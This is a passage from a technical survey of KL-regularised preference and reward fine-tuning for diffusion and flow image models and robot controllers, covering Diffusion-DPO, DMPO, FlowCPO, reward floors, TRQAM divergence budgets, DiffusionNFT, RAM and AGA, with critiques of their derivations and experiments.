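The reference's predictions appear only in the factor $S(-u)$, so they affect how strongly a pair changes the network but not the direction of the change. The factor is 0.5 at the start of training and about 0.20 for the worked pair. If $K$ were 200, the same errors would give $u=14$ and a factor below one in a million, and the pair would have almost no further influence. A larger $\beta$ limits drift from the reference because a smaller change in the preferred direction is enough to make the factor small.

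The gradient of an explicit path-wise penalty pulls the network back towards the reference wherever the two differ, whereas in Diffusion-DPO only conflicting preferences can pull it back. If four out of five people preferred the first image, the loss would be lowest when the sigmoid's argument was $\log4\approx1.39$, almost exactly the value in the example. With a single recorded choice, the loss keeps falling as the argument grows, so no finite value minimizes it for that pair.

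### Forward or reverse KL

Li and colleagues argue that Diffusion-DPO minimises a KL divergence in the wrong direction. The divergence in question compares the fine-tuned model with the reward-weighted target, so "forward" here means an average over the target. They extend the trajectory loss from two images to a very large number of samples from the reference. In that limit, its gradient equals the gradient of

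$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p^*\,\|\,\hat p), \qquad \hat p^*\propto q\,e^{R}, \qquad \hat p\propto p^{\beta}q^{1-\beta},$$

where all the distributions are over trajectories. The step-by-step loss used in practice is then an upper bound on this objective. Because the forward KL is mode covering, a network that cannot match the target exactly will tend to spread over all the kinds of image that people prefer. Li and colleagues say that this leads to blurry or diluted generations.

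The result applies to an idealised version of the method. Real training uses two images per comparison, and the images in Pick-a-Pic v2 came from models other than the ones being fine-tuned. Both directions of the KL divergence also have the same minimum if the network can represent the target, so the direction matters only when capacity, data or training time is limited.

Their alternative, Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization (DMPO), reverses the order of the arguments. For a single pair, the model implies the probabilities $S(u)$ and $S(-u)$ for the two possible choices, while the label assigns them $1-\delta$ and $\delta$, with a small $\delta$ such as 0.01. The DMPO loss is the KL divergence from the first distribution to the second:

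$$S(u)\log\frac{S(u)}{1-\delta}+S(-u)\log\frac{S(-u)}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta=0$, the KL in the opposite order is $-\log S(u)$, which is the Diffusion-DPO loss.

Diffusion-DPO puts the most weight on pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, while DMPO puts little weight on them. At $u=-5$, where the model strongly favours the rejected image, the derivative of the Diffusion-DPO loss has magnitude 0.99, about twice its value at $u=0$. For DMPO with $\delta=0.01$, the magnitude falls from 1.15 at $u=0$ to 0.06 at $u=-5$. The DMPO loss also has a finite minimum at $u=\log99\approx4.6$ and rises again beyond it. The nonzero $\delta$ causes this minimum, and adding the same $\delta$ to Diffusion-DPO would produce it too.

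DMPO uses the same two approximations, but its loss is not convex everywhere. Li and colleagues argue that training stays in the convex region because $u$ starts near zero and increases. For $\delta=0.01$, their formula for the second derivative gives a lower edge of about $u=-0.4$ for that region. The value of $u$ at individual steps can easily fall below this edge even if the average does not, and then Jensen's inequality no longer guarantees an upper bound.

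### What changing the direction achieved

In a two-dimensional test, Li and colleagues drew preferred points from two Gaussian clusters, 60% from one and 40% from the other. Diffusion-DPO spread its samples fairly evenly across the preferred region, while DMPO concentrated on the larger cluster. Li and colleagues consider DMPO's result better aligned. But if the clusters represented the tastes of two groups of people, concentrating on the larger one would neglect 40% of the recorded preferences.

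They then trained image models on Pick-a-Pic v2. The table gives the average ImageReward on the dataset's test prompts and the share of prompts for which DMPO's image had a higher PickScore than Diffusion-DPO's.

| Base model | ImageReward, original | ImageReward, Diffusion-DPO | ImageReward, DMPO | PickScore wins for DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | −0.15 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 73.4% |
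| SDXL | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 51.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.98 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 54.5% |

DMPO had a large advantage over Diffusion-DPO only on the oldest model. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached an ImageReward of 0.50 on that model, so most of the improvement over Diffusion-DPO did not require a different preference loss. On SDXL, the two methods were almost even on PickScore, and Diffusion-DPO had the higher aesthetic score on 55% of prompts. For these two models, Li and colleagues compared their own training runs with publicly released Diffusion-DPO checkpoints, so other differences in training may also have contributed. Their comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 is better controlled, and the difference is small.

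Human raters also preferred DMPO to every baseline in a study with 100 prompts, again on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Li and colleagues also claim greater diversity, but their tables contain only preference, quality and prompt-matching scores, which don't measure whether concentrating on the main mode reduced variety.

### FlowCPO

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCPO*, classify the same family of methods the opposite way. They call FlowDPO, which replaces the noise errors in Diffusion-DPO with velocity errors, an implicit reverse-KL method, though they describe this link as heuristic. Their label refers to the objective DPO starts from, which has a reverse-KL penalty towards the reference, while Li and colleagues' label refers to how the resulting loss fits the model to preference data.

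FlowCPO is a forward-KL method for fixed pairs. It keeps a moving average of the network's recent weights, whose velocity is $v_{\text{old}}$, and forms two mixtures with a weight $m$, normally 0.5:

$$v_+ = (1-m)\,v_{\text{old}}+m\,v_p, \qquad v_- = (1+m)\,v_{\text{old}}-m\,v_p.$$

Training fits $v_+$ to the preferred images and $v_-$ to the rejected ones, using the ordinary flow-matching loss. Since $v_p$ enters $v_-$ with a minus sign, fitting the rejected images pushes the trained network away from them. Han and colleagues prove that the sum of the two losses, plus a constant, bounds the corresponding forward KLs. The proof requires limits on how quickly the velocity varies, and the constant can be large, so a low loss does not guarantee a small divergence.

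The loss is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. Han and colleagues contrast it with a simplified FlowDPO loss, which subtracts the rejected image's error from the preferred image's error and can therefore fall without limit as the rejected error grows. The contrast applies only to this simplified version, because the full FlowDPO loss contains the log-sigmoid and is also never negative.

FlowCPO controls drift even less directly than Diffusion-DPO. Apart from a constant, its loss equals $m$ times the simplified loss plus

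$$m(m-1)\,\mathbb E\|v_p-v_{\text{old}}\|^2_{\text{preferred}}+m(m+1)\,\mathbb E\|v_p-v_{\text{old}}\|^2_{\text{rejected}}.$$

At $m=0.5$ the coefficients are −0.25 and 0.75, so the extra terms slightly encourage rapid change on preferred images and discourage it on rejected ones. These terms measure distance from the moving average, which covers roughly the last 100 updates at the decay of 0.99 that Han and colleagues use. They therefore limit how fast the model changes, but not its total distance from the pretrained model. The in-domain training uses the frozen reference only to generate the images.

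### How much control of drift remains

The derivation of Diffusion-DPO begins with a bound on the endpoint KL, but the final loss provides no such bound. Expanding the errors shows why. Let $d=\hat\epsilon_p-\hat\epsilon_q$ be the difference between the two models' predictions at a noised image. Then

$$\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_p\|^2-\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_q\|^2 = \|d\|^2-2\,d\cdot(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_q).$$

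The path-wise KL adds up the squared difference $\|d\|^2$. This term enters the loss with a positive sign for the preferred image and a negative sign for the rejected one, so moving away from the reference raises the loss on the preferred image and lowers it on the rejected one. Both images come from a fixed dataset, so the loss is unaffected if the network changes its predictions at states that its own sampler visits but the dataset does not cover.

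The remaining effect is that each pair's influence weakens as $u$ grows, and Han and colleagues' experiments suggest that this matters a good deal. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on images generated by a frozen copy of the model, pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 16 images for each prompt. One set of pairs used the GenEval composition score, and another used an average of three preference scores. RFT, a baseline, trains on the preferred images only. The table gives results at a guidance scale of 3, where the guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt influences the image.

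| Training pairs and method | GenEval | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.59 | 5.38 | 0.71 |
| Composition: RFT | 0.74 | 5.40 | 1.02 |
| Composition: FlowDPO | 0.81 | 5.36 | 1.08 |
| Composition: simplified FlowDPO | 0.70 | 4.70 | −0.28 |
| Composition: FlowCPO | 0.84 | 5.27 | 1.00 |
| Preference: RFT | 0.69 | 5.41 | 1.06 |
| Preference: FlowDPO | 0.39 | 5.56 | 1.04 |
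| Preference: FlowCPO | 0.65 | 5.54 | 1.25 |

Simplified FlowDPO omits the sigmoid, which removes all influence of the reference model. It improved composition but ruined general quality, while full FlowDPO improved composition more and kept quality close to or above the original model's. So the implicit restraint from the reference model prevents some over-optimisation.

When trained on the preference pairs, FlowDPO raised the aesthetic score and ImageReward, but its composition score fell from 0.59 to 0.39. RFT has no reference term, yet it improved on all three measures, probably because it only imitates images that the original model could already produce. The drop in composition therefore seems to come from pushing the model away from rejected images. Han and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its score on the training target, which would not have favoured models that kept their other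 abilities.

FlowCPO avoided this loss and had the best task scores, including 0.87 for text rendering against 0.74 for FlowDPO. It scored three points higher than FlowDPO on composition but slightly lower on all six general preference scores. When the training pairs came from other models, FlowCPO still had the best composition score, while RFT led on ImageReward and several other measures.

The choice of $\beta$ offers some control, but not a predictable amount. In Manujith and colleagues' sweep on SDXL, for which they name Diffusion-DPO as an example of the alignment method, PickScore stayed between 0.2308 and 0.2314 for every $\beta$ from 1,000 to 10,000. At 500 it dropped to 0.2273, and the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 0.3757 to 0.3628. Halving $\beta$ from 1,000 to 500 therefore did more harm than a tenfold change above 1,000, and a developer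 can't tell from the training loss where the threshold lies. To find out how far the model has moved, the developer has to sample trajectories from it and compute the path-wise KL separately.

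## Reward floors and divergence budgets

Choosing $\beta$ by trial and error is laborious partly because the same value allows different amounts of divergence when the reward or sampler changes. $\beta$ only sets how much reward offsets each nat of divergence. A developer can more easily specify a sufficient average reward or a maximum divergence. Either can serve as a constraint, and the training algorithm then finds $\beta$.

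### A floor for each reward

Khalafi and colleagues ask for the smallest path-wise KL at which every reward reaches a minimum:

$$\min_p\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{0:T}\,\|\,q_{0:T}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{p}[r_i(x_0)] \ge f_i \;\text{ for } i=1,\dots,m,$$

where $f_i$ is the floor for reward $r_i$. Their formula for the endpoint KL needs exact scores, so they keep it for combining pretrained models, where they minimise the largest divergence to any of the models. With five copies of Stable Diffusion, each fine-tuned on a different reward, equal weights lowered some rewards by up to 30%, while the weights found this way improved all of them.

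To solve the problem with floors, they form the Lagrangian, which adds a price for missing each floor:

$$L(p,\lambda) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{0:T}\,\|\,q_{0:T}) - \sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\big(\mathbb E_p[r_i(x_0)]-f_i\big), \qquad \lambda_i\ge0.$$

If the multipliers $\lambda_i$ are fixed, minimising $L$ is equivalent to optimising the usual penalised objective with the combined reward $\sum_i\lambda_i r_i$ and $\beta=1$. For a single reward, this is the same as using that reward with $\beta=1/\lambda$. The multipliers are therefore reward weights learned during training.

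In the earlier example, the reference produces two images equally often, with rewards 1 and 0. With a floor of 0.9, the solution produces the better image 90% of the time and has a KL of about 0.37 nats. The multiplier is $\log 9\approx2.2$, which corresponds to $\beta\approx0.46$. It is also the rate at which the KL increases with the floor, so raising the floor from 0.90 to 0.91 adds about $2.2\times0.01=0.022$ nats. If a reward would meet its floor without the constraint, its multiplier is zero. Khalafi and colleagues suggest looking for an unusually large multiplier, because relaxing the corresponding floor slightly can reduce the divergence a lot.

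### Finding the multipliers

The algorithm starts with equal multipliers and alternates between two updates. It first takes several gradient steps on the network to lower $L$ with the multipliers fixed. It then generates images, averages each reward, and changes the multipliers so as to raise $L$. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda_i$ is $f_i-\mathbb E_p[r_i]$, so with a step size $\rho$ the second update is

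$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda_i+\rho\,(f_i-\mathbb E_p[r_i(x_0)])\big).$$

A multiplier rises while its reward is below the floor and falls once the reward is above it.

The update printed in the paper has the opposite sign. Both the main text and the algorithm listing add $\rho\,(\mathbb E_p[r_i]-f_i)$, although the Lagrangian is the one above. In the two-image example with $\rho=5$, the optimal model for a starting multiplier of 1 produces the better image 73% of the time. The correct rule raises the multiplier to 1.84 and then 2.03, approaching 2.2. The printed rule lowers it to 0.16 and then to zero, where it stays, and the model returns to the reference. The paper's formula for the dual function, the minimum of $L$ for given multipliers, is also missing a term. It gives $-\log Z(\lambda)$, where $Z(\lambda)$ is the normaliser of the reward-weighted distribution, but omits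 $\sum_i\lambda_i f_i$, so it does not depend on the floors.

The experiments probably used the correct rule. The printed rule would have removed the weight from any reward that started below its floor, but Khalafi and colleagues report that their models typically met floors of up to one standard deviation above the pretrained average with little violation.

### What the duality theorem assumes

The alternating algorithm relies on strong duality, which means that the smallest KL that satisfies the floors equals the largest value, over all multipliers, of the minimised Lagrangian. Without strong duality, there may be no multipliers for which the constrained solution minimises $L$.

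Khalafi and colleagues prove strong duality by assuming that at least one model exceeds every reward floor and that the class of score functions can induce any distribution over trajectories. They call the second assumption mild because diffusion models use very large networks. The KL is convex and the expected rewards are linear over all trajectory distributions, so a standard theorem of convex optimisation applies.

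However, a larger network does not make the assumption true, because the network sets only the mean of each Gaussian step. It cannot change the distribution of the starting noise or give a single step two separate peaks, so the assumption is false for every sampler with a finite number of steps. The distributions the sampler can produce also don't form a convex set, since a mixture of two Gaussians with different means is not a Gaussian.

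Enforcing a reward floor with a Lagrange multiplier can fail even for a one-step sampler. Suppose the reference draws from $\mathcal N(0,1)$, the network can change only the mean, and the reward is 1 if the sample exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The smallest mean that meets a floor of 0.25 is 2.33, which gives a KL divergence of 2.70 nats. The optimal value of the dual problem is only 2.19 nats. At the multiplier that attains it, about 8.83, two means minimise the Lagrangian, with success rates of roughly 0.2% and 63%. An algorithm that fully minimised the Lagrangian at each round would jump between them instead of settling near 25%.

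Finer steps reduce the problem. In continuous time and under the usual regularity conditions, a suitable drift reproduces the best trajectory distribution for any multipliers, as long as we compare only distributions with the same Gaussian start. These distributions form a convex set, so a corrected version of the theorem holds in that limit. The experiments used 15 sampling steps, and nobody has measured the duality gap at that number of steps.

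Strong duality also does not establish which images the solution generates. For finished samples, the paper correctly derives the reward-weighted distribution as the optimum. Because of the starting-noise bias, that result does not hold for trajectories with a fixed start unless the sampler is memoryless. A floor can hide this bias. In the earlier example with two starting noises, a floor of 80% dogs would give the correct share of dogs but the wrong ratio of breeds.

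Reward floors remove one difficulty of setting $\beta$ by hand. For networks that remain exact scores, changing the sampler noise multiplies the path-wise KL by a constant. If that constant is greater than one, the change strengthens the penalty under a fixed $\beta$. With floors, the multipliers grow by the same constant, so the finished images stay the same.

### Stable Diffusion with several floors

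Khalafi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with LoRA, building on AlignProp, a method that differentiates the reward through the sampling run. The rewards have very different scales. The pretrained model's aesthetic score averages 5.15 with a standard deviation of 0.44, while its score on HPS, a model of human preferences, averages 0.267 with a standard deviation of 0.006. They therefore subtracted the pretrained model's average from each reward and divided by the pretrained model's standard deviation. A floor of 0.5 then always means an improvement of half a standard deviation.

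The first experiment combined the preference model MPS with two rewards that penalise saturated colours and local contrast, both of which training on MPS alone tends to exaggerate. Local contrast was measured as the average difference in brightness between an image and a blurred copy. The floors were 0.5 for both MPS and saturation and 0.25 for contrast. In a baseline that gave each reward a weight of 0.2, the two easy rewards, saturation and contrast, improved, but MPS fell below its starting value. The constrained run came close to meeting all three floors.

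The second experiment set floors of 0.5 for MPS, HPS, PickScore and the aesthetic score. The model was trained on 45 animal prompts and tested on six other animals. The equal-weight baseline raised some rewards far more than others and neglected HPS. The constrained run raised each reward to about its floor and ended with a smaller KL to the pretrained model. It took 64 minutes on one GPU, compared with 60 for the baseline.

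The smaller KL is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two models did not reach the same rewards, and a model that overshoots one reward will usually have drifted further. The theory also implies that, when strong duality holds, a weighted objective with the right weights would have the same solution as the constrained problem. The benefit of floors is finding those weights in one training run, so a fair test would compare that run with a search over fixed weights.

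Further runs varied the floors for saturation and contrast, with either MPS or PickScore as the main reward. The table shows the final multiplier for saturation and the reported KL.

| Floor | MPS: saturation multiplier | MPS: KL | PickScore: saturation multiplier | PickScore: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.177 | 0.014 | 0.136 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.296 | 0.000 | 0.109 |
| 1.0 | 1.195 | 0.332 | 1.020 | 0.293 |

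The multipliers and the KL are both largest at the highest floor, as expected. But in the PickScore runs, the KL falls from 0.136 to 0.109 when the floor rises from 0.25 to 0.5. If nothing else changed, at least one of these runs had not reached the optimum, because raising a floor cannot lower the smallest possible KL.

The KL values also look too small. At a floor of 1.0, the saturation reward ended within about 0.06 standard deviations of its target. If that reward is roughly normally distributed under the pretrained model, raising its average by 0.94 standard deviations takes at least $0.94^2/2\approx0.44$ nats, more than either value in the last row. The paper may have averaged the divergence over steps or scaled it in some other way, so it is safer to compare these values only between its own runs.

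The listed settings for the alignment runs also omit the sampler noise. They include the number of steps but no value for $\eta$ or $\sigma_t$, and without one of these we can't convert the KL to another sampler. The settings list a KL penalty of 0.1, but it's unclear whether it applies to the constrained runs, the baseline or both.

### A budget for the divergence

Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching (TRQAM), from Dong and colleagues, reverses the arrangement. It fine-tunes robot controllers that generate actions by flow matching, and it maximises a learned prediction $Q$ of how well an action will turn out, subject to a limit $B$ on the path-wise KL:

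$$\max_p\; \mathbb E_p[Q(x_0)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{0:T}\,\|\,q_{0:T})\le B.$$

The Lagrangian is $\mathbb E_p[Q]-\beta\,(D_{\mathrm{KL}}-B)$, so the penalty weight $\beta$ is now the multiplier. The update raises it when the model exceeds its budget:

$$\beta\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\beta+\rho\,(\hat D-B)\big),$$

where $\hat D$ is a moving average of the estimated path-wise KL.

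When duality holds, floors and budgets select models from the same family. In the two-image example, a floor of 0.9 and a budget of 0.37 nats lead to the same model. They behave differently when the task is harder than expected. If the reference produced the better image only 1% of the time, the algorithm would move the model 3.8 nats from the reference to meet a floor of 0.9. With a budget of 0.37 nats, the resulting model would produce the better image only 18% of the time. A budget is therefore safer when the reward is unreliable, because a faulty reward cannot move the model further from the reference than the developer allowed.

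This matters in robot control because $Q$ is a network trained partly on its own predictions, so its errors can build up. Dong and colleagues argue that no fixed weight on the KL penalty is right throughout training. If the weight is low enough for the controller to benefit from accurate predictions, it also lets inaccurate predictions move the controller far from its pretrained behaviour.

Gao and colleagues' earlier method, Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization, also limits a controller's path-wise KL, but it uses a penalty whose weight is chosen in advance. Because the weight is fixed, the drift depends on the scale of the predicted values. If those values all doubled, the penalty would be half as strong relative to them.

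### How TRQAM enforces the budget

TRQAM uses the memoryless schedule, and its training loss already contains the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained velocities. The KL estimate is a weighted sum of these squared differences, so it needs no extra network evaluations. The step size for $\beta$ is 0.01, so $\beta$ rises by 1 over 100 updates if the KL stays 1 nat above the budget.

Dong and colleagues attribute TRQAM's tight control to putting $\beta$ inside the equation for the sampling process, rather than adding $\beta\hat D$ as an external penalty to an otherwise fixed Adjoint Matching loss. On two simulated manipulation tasks with a budget of 0.1 nats, TRQAM stayed close to the budget, while the version with the external penalty went well above it and succeeded less often.

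The explanation is less convincing than the result. The sampler's noise follows the memoryless schedule and its drift comes from the network, so $\beta$ does not change the path-wise KL of a given network. TRQAM's estimator doesn't contain $\beta$ either. Multiplying out the loss shows that $\beta$ only divides the gradient of $Q$ and rescales the whole loss. TRQAM is therefore ordinary Adjoint Matching with a penalty weight that changes during training.

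The printed losses suggest that the external penalty was also less effective because it is weaker at the same $\beta$. With $T$ sampling steps and fixed trajectories, minimising the combined loss divides the fitted push by $1+\beta/(2T)$. The controllers used 10 steps, so $\beta=20$ halves the push, whereas in TRQAM it divides the push by 20. The external penalty therefore needs a much larger $\beta$ to have the same effect, and a larger step size might have allowed it to keep to the budget. The experiment does not separate this difference in strength from the placement of $\beta$.

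The theory behind the update also assumes that the achievable trajectory distributions form a convex set. Dong and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, but it again fails for a sampler with 10 Gaussian steps. They also measure the KL of the current network, while exact dual descent would use the network that is optimal for the current $\beta$. The update still moves $\beta$ in the right direction, and in their experiments the measured KL increased with the budget, which they set to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 nats.

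By Pinsker's inequality, a budget of 0.1 nats keeps the change in the probability of any kind of action below about 22 percentage points. However, the KL estimate averages over the situations in a training batch, so the controller can exceed the budget in some situations even when the average is within it.

### What the budget gained

Dong and colleagues tested TRQAM on 50 tasks from OGBench, a collection of simulated navigation, manipulation and puzzle problems. All methods started from the same pretrained controller and trained for a million steps on recorded data, with eight random seeds. TRQAM's average success rate was 68%. DSRL, which leaves the pretrained controller frozen and learns which starting noise to feed it, reached 46%. QAM, the same method as TRQAM without an adaptive weight, reached 35%, and a variant of QAM with an extra network that edits the actions reached 45%.

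TRQAM's gains varied widely between domains. On a 4-by-4 puzzle, it succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 61% for DSRL and 1% for QAM. On the four-cube arrangement task, TRQAM scored 19% and QAM 18%. On a medium-sized maze for a humanoid robot, TRQAM scored 84%, below another baseline's 93%. On one task from that maze domain, TRQAM learned much faster from the pretrained controller than from scratch, while QAM gained little from pretraining. This fits the idea that a budget protects useful behaviour that an unreliable $Q$ would otherwise destroy.

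The developer still has to search for a good budget. Dong and colleagues tried eight values from 0.5 to 4 nats in each domain, using two of its five tasks and separate random seeds. They chose 0.5 for five of the ten domains, but 4 for the 4-by-4 puzzle. For the largest maze, they used 0.5 while training on recorded data and then 3 once the robot could collect its own, because the tighter budget slowed exploration. The baselines had similar per-domain tuning, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The developer can check a budget against a measured divergence, whereas the effect of the number it replaces depends on the scale of the reward.

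The endpoint KL that a path-wise budget allows depends on the sampler. At $\eta=0.5$, a budget of 1 nat would allow exact-score models an endpoint KL of only 0.64 nats. TRQAM avoids this difference by training at $\eta=1$, but the same budgets would be stricter for a sampler with less noise.

### Changing the strength at sampling time

Both kinds of constraint fix the trade-off before training ends. DeRaDiff and Diffusion Blend let the user change it afterwards by mixing the fine-tuned model with the reference during sampling. When the two models share a noise schedule, both methods take the reference score and add a chosen multiple of the fine-tuned score minus the reference score. A multiple of one half approximates doubling the penalty weight, a multiple of zero recovers the reference, and a multiple above one approximates a weaker penalty than the one used in training. Each sampling step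 requires evaluating both networks.

The imitation is exact when the score difference is proportional to $1/\beta$ at every noise level. This holds in the Gaussian example with a linear reward, where halving the difference moves the mean from 2 to 1, the optimum for twice the penalty weight.

For most rewards, halving the score difference between the fine-tuned model and the reference only approximates doubling the penalty weight $\beta$. Suppose the reference generates $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and the reward is $-(x-a)^2$. The optimal model has mean $0.8a$ and variance 0.2 at $\beta=0.5$, and mean $0.67a$ and variance 0.33 at $\beta=1$. Starting from the $\beta=0.5$ model and halving the score difference, with the stochastic sampler at $\eta=1$, gives mean $0.55a$ and variance 0.40, which is closer to the reference than the optimum at $\beta=1$.

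Manujith and colleagues' test on SDXL would probably not detect an error of this kind. The average PickScore of their blended models differed from that of the retrained models by about 0.00036, but the retrained models' scores differed by only 0.0006 between $\beta=1{,}000$ and $\beta=10{,}000$. A gap of 0.00036 could therefore correspond to a large difference in effective penalty weight. Comparing the path-wise KL of the blended and retrained models would be a more sensitive test.

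A developer could also choose the multiple by the path-wise KL instead of the nominal weight. At each state the blended sampler visits, the squared score difference from the reference equals the squared difference between the two networks' scores times the square of the multiple. The developer can therefore use generated samples to estimate the divergence at several multiples and keep the largest one within a budget, without training another model.

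## Penalties on re-noised samples and on the output distribution

TRQAM can hold a model to a budget because it measures the divergence at the states the sampler visited. Many methods from 2026 discard those states. They generate a finished sample, add Gaussian noise to it again as in pretraining, and penalise the squared velocity difference from the reference at the resulting state:

$$\mathbb E_{x_0\sim p_0,\,t,\,\epsilon}\Big[w(t)\,\big\|v_p(x_t,t)-v_q(x_t,t)\big\|^2\Big], \qquad x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon.$$

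The developer chooses the time weight $w(t)$. The reward enters similarly, through the denoising loss on the re-noised sample multiplied by the sample's advantage. Training then requires no stored trajectories, and any sampler can produce the images, including a fast deterministic one. Passaro and colleagues compared two methods of this kind, DiffusionNFT and RAM, with Flow-GRPO on the GenEval composition task. DiffusionNFT reached a score of 0.95 about 24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, and RAM about 52 times as fast.

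### When the penalty equals the path-wise KL

In continuous time, and in terms of velocities, the path-wise KL is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\left(\frac{1+\eta^2}{2\eta}\right)^2\int_0^1\frac{1-t}{t}\;\mathbb E_{x_t\sim p_t}\big\|v_p(x_t,t)-v_q(x_t,t)\big\|^2dt.$$

*Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) derives the same weight, although its $\eta_t$ is the square of the $\eta$ used here. The penalty equals this integral only if $w(t)$ includes the factor $(1-t)/t$ and the re-noised states have the same distribution at each noise level as the states the sampler visits. The second condition holds if the fine-tuned sampler still reverses the noising process, so that adding noise to its finished samples reproduces the distribution of its intermediate states.

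A Gaussian example shows how the penalties differ when the fine-tuned network's scores are not exact for the distribution it generates. The noising process is $dX=-X\,du+\sqrt2\,dW$ with a horizon of 10, and the reference generates $\mathcal N(0,1)$, whose score is $-x$. Fine-tuning changes the network's output to $-1.5x$ at every noise level. With $\eta=1$, the finished samples and nearly all the intermediate states have variance 0.5, but adding noise to the finished samples brings the variance back towards 1. The correctly weighted penalty on re-noised samples is then 2.44 nats, while the path-wise KL is 1.28 and the endpoint KL is 0.10. A network with the exact scores for the same output distribution would give 0.10 for all three.

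In practice the time weight is usually wrong too. For example, RAM draws $t$ with density $2t$, so a squared velocity difference at $t=0.1$ counts one ninth as much as one at $t=0.9$, when it should count 81 times as much. Its penalty is therefore strongest at the noisy end of the path, where the composition of an image takes shape, and weak near the clean end.

A practical drawback of the correct weight is that it goes to infinity as $t$ approaches zero. With exact scores, the velocity difference shrinks in proportion to $t$, so the integral stays finite. But the squared velocity difference of a network in training may stay at some value $\delta^2$ near the clean end, in which case each tenfold reduction in the smallest noise level adds about $2.3\,\delta^2$ nats to the integral.

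### DiffusionNFT and RAM

DiffusionNFT uses the same two velocity mixtures as FlowCPO, one that moves from a recent copy of the model towards the current model and one that moves away from it. It applies both to every generated image, with weights $(1+A)/2$ and $(1-A)/2$, where $A$ is the advantage clipped to between −1 and 1. With mixing weight $m$ and $v_{\text{old}}$ for the recent copy's velocity, the loss equals, apart from a constant,

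$$m^2\|v_p-v_{\text{old}}\|^2-2mA\,(v_p-v_{\text{old}})\cdot(\epsilon-x_0-v_{\text{old}}).$$

As in FlowCPO, the squared term slows each change but does not limit the total drift from the pretrained model. Passaro and colleagues report that the public DiffusionNFT code also adds a penalty for deviating from the pretrained velocity, with a default weight of $10^{-4}$. The DiffusionNFT paper does not describe this penalty.

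RAM, short for Reinforce Adjoint Matching, does anchor the model to the pretrained reference. Its implemented loss is

$$\Big\|v_p-\Big(v_q+\frac{A}{\alpha}\,(\epsilon-x_0-v_{\text{old}})\Big)\Big\|^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reward. An image with zero advantage pulls the model back to the reference, and a positive advantage shifts the target towards the velocity that leads to that image. RAM starts from the control problem behind Adjoint Matching but drops the term for penalties still to come along the path. Passaro and colleagues consider the control derivation poorly justified without that term. They treat RAM as regression on the model's own samples, weighted by reward, so its optimum need not be the reward-weighted distribution even if the anchor had the correct time weight.

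### Why the exact weights are hard to train with

Xu and colleagues connect these losses to Flow-GRPO through the path density ratio from Girsanov's theorem. Differentiating that ratio gives an update that multiplies the final advantage by the random noise of each step, as Flow-GRPO does. They replace the noise by its average effect, which depends on the gradient of $V_t(x)=\mathbb E[A\mid x_t=x]$, the expected advantage from a noisy state. If the recent copy's sampler reverses the noising process at $\eta=1$, Bayes' rule gives

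$$\nabla V_t(x_t)=-\frac{1-t}{t}\;\mathbb E\big[A\,(\epsilon-x_0-v_{\text{old}})\mid x_t\big].$$

The reward terms in DiffusionNFT and RAM contain one sample of this average. Their speed advantage over Flow-GRPO may therefore come from a less noisy estimate of the same gradient. To check this, Xu and colleagues generated 128 trajectories for each of four prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The type of estimate used in Flow-GRPO had 13.8 times the variance of the one-sample estimate. Averaging over a group of 24 images, with more weight on images that could plausibly have produced the noisy state, cut the variance by a further 67.5%.

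Even with the less noisy estimate, training became unstable and failed when it used the time weights from the derivation. With bounded weights, the model learned much faster than with the original objective. Xu and colleagues recommend weights that keep every term bounded at all noise levels. For the squared distance from the recent copy, a weight of $(1-t)^a$ with a tuned exponent $a$ worked best. Like the weight of the path-wise KL, it is largest near the clean end, but it stays finite there. (One sentence in their results swaps this weight with the one for the reward term, which contradicts their ablations.) With the group average and these weights, training on the text-rendering task was about three times as fast as with DiffusionNFT.

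The experiment examined the reward update and the distance from the recent copy. It did not separately test the correct weight on a penalty towards the pretrained model, although the same infinite factor appears there.

### Separating stability from drift control

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Anchors Shift the Target* that an anchor to the recent copy also distorts what the model learns from good images. The anchor is there because of bad images. Multiplying the denoising loss by a negative advantage pushes the prediction away from the image's velocity, increasingly hard as the error grows. DiffusionNFT's squared term stops this runaway, but it also moves the target for good images. With $m=1$ and an advantage of 0.5, the loss-minimising prediction lies halfway between the recent copy's velocity and the image's. Lowering $m$ to 0.1 puts it five times as far from the recent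 copy's velocity as the image's velocity is.

Advantage-Gated Adaptation (AGA) applies the plain denoising loss to images with positive advantages. For images with negative advantages, it uses a push of fixed size and direction, computed from the recent copy of the model. This stabilises the updates but does not limit total drift, so AGA adds a separate penalty towards the frozen pretrained model.

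On text rendering, AGA reached an accuracy of 0.94, with an ImageReward of 0.83 on general prompts. The best DiffusionNFT-style rule in the same test matched that accuracy but had a lower ImageReward of 0.67. The run with RAM's reward term improved quickly at first and then collapsed, ending at an accuracy of 0.34 and an ImageReward of −1.74. That run combined the reward term with a very light penalty towards the reference, so it did not test RAM's own loss, which has a stronger penalty.

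### Classifier-free guidance

The penalty also depends on which version of the pretrained model serves as the reference. Most text-to-image models sample with classifier-free guidance. The network predicts one velocity $v^c$ with the prompt and another, $v^\varnothing$, without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$G^\gamma=\gamma\,v^c+(1-\gamma)\,v^\varnothing = v^\varnothing+\gamma\,(v^c-v^\varnothing).$$

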